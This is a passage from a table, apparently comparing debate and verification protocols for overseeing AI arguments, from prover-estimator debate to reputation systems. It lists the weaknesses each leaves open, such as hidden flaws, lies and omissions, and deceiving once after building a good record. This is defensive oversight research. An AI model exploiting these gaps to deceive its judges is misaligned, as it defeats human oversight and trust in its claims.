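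| Competing provers | defects that an opponent can find and show | answering challenges | flaws that the opponent cannot locate |
| Prover-estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues | the advantage from hiding a flaw that neither side can locate | losing arguments that are sensitive to small errors, including long proofs | mistakes by the human judge; whether trained agents learn honest play |
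| Restricted language | checks that take too long | losing statements that the language cannot express | lies and omissions |
| Limit on letters | single arguments that exceed a known amount of work | losing or splitting larger arguments | large numbers of small arguments; contradictions spread across arguments |
| Charge for checking time | one speaker using up everyone's time | running out of time for hard but valid arguments | multiple identities; simple claims that are expensive to refute |
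| Reputation based on behaviour | some repeated dishonesty | wrongful suspicion; less trust in newcomers | a single deception after a good record; new identities |
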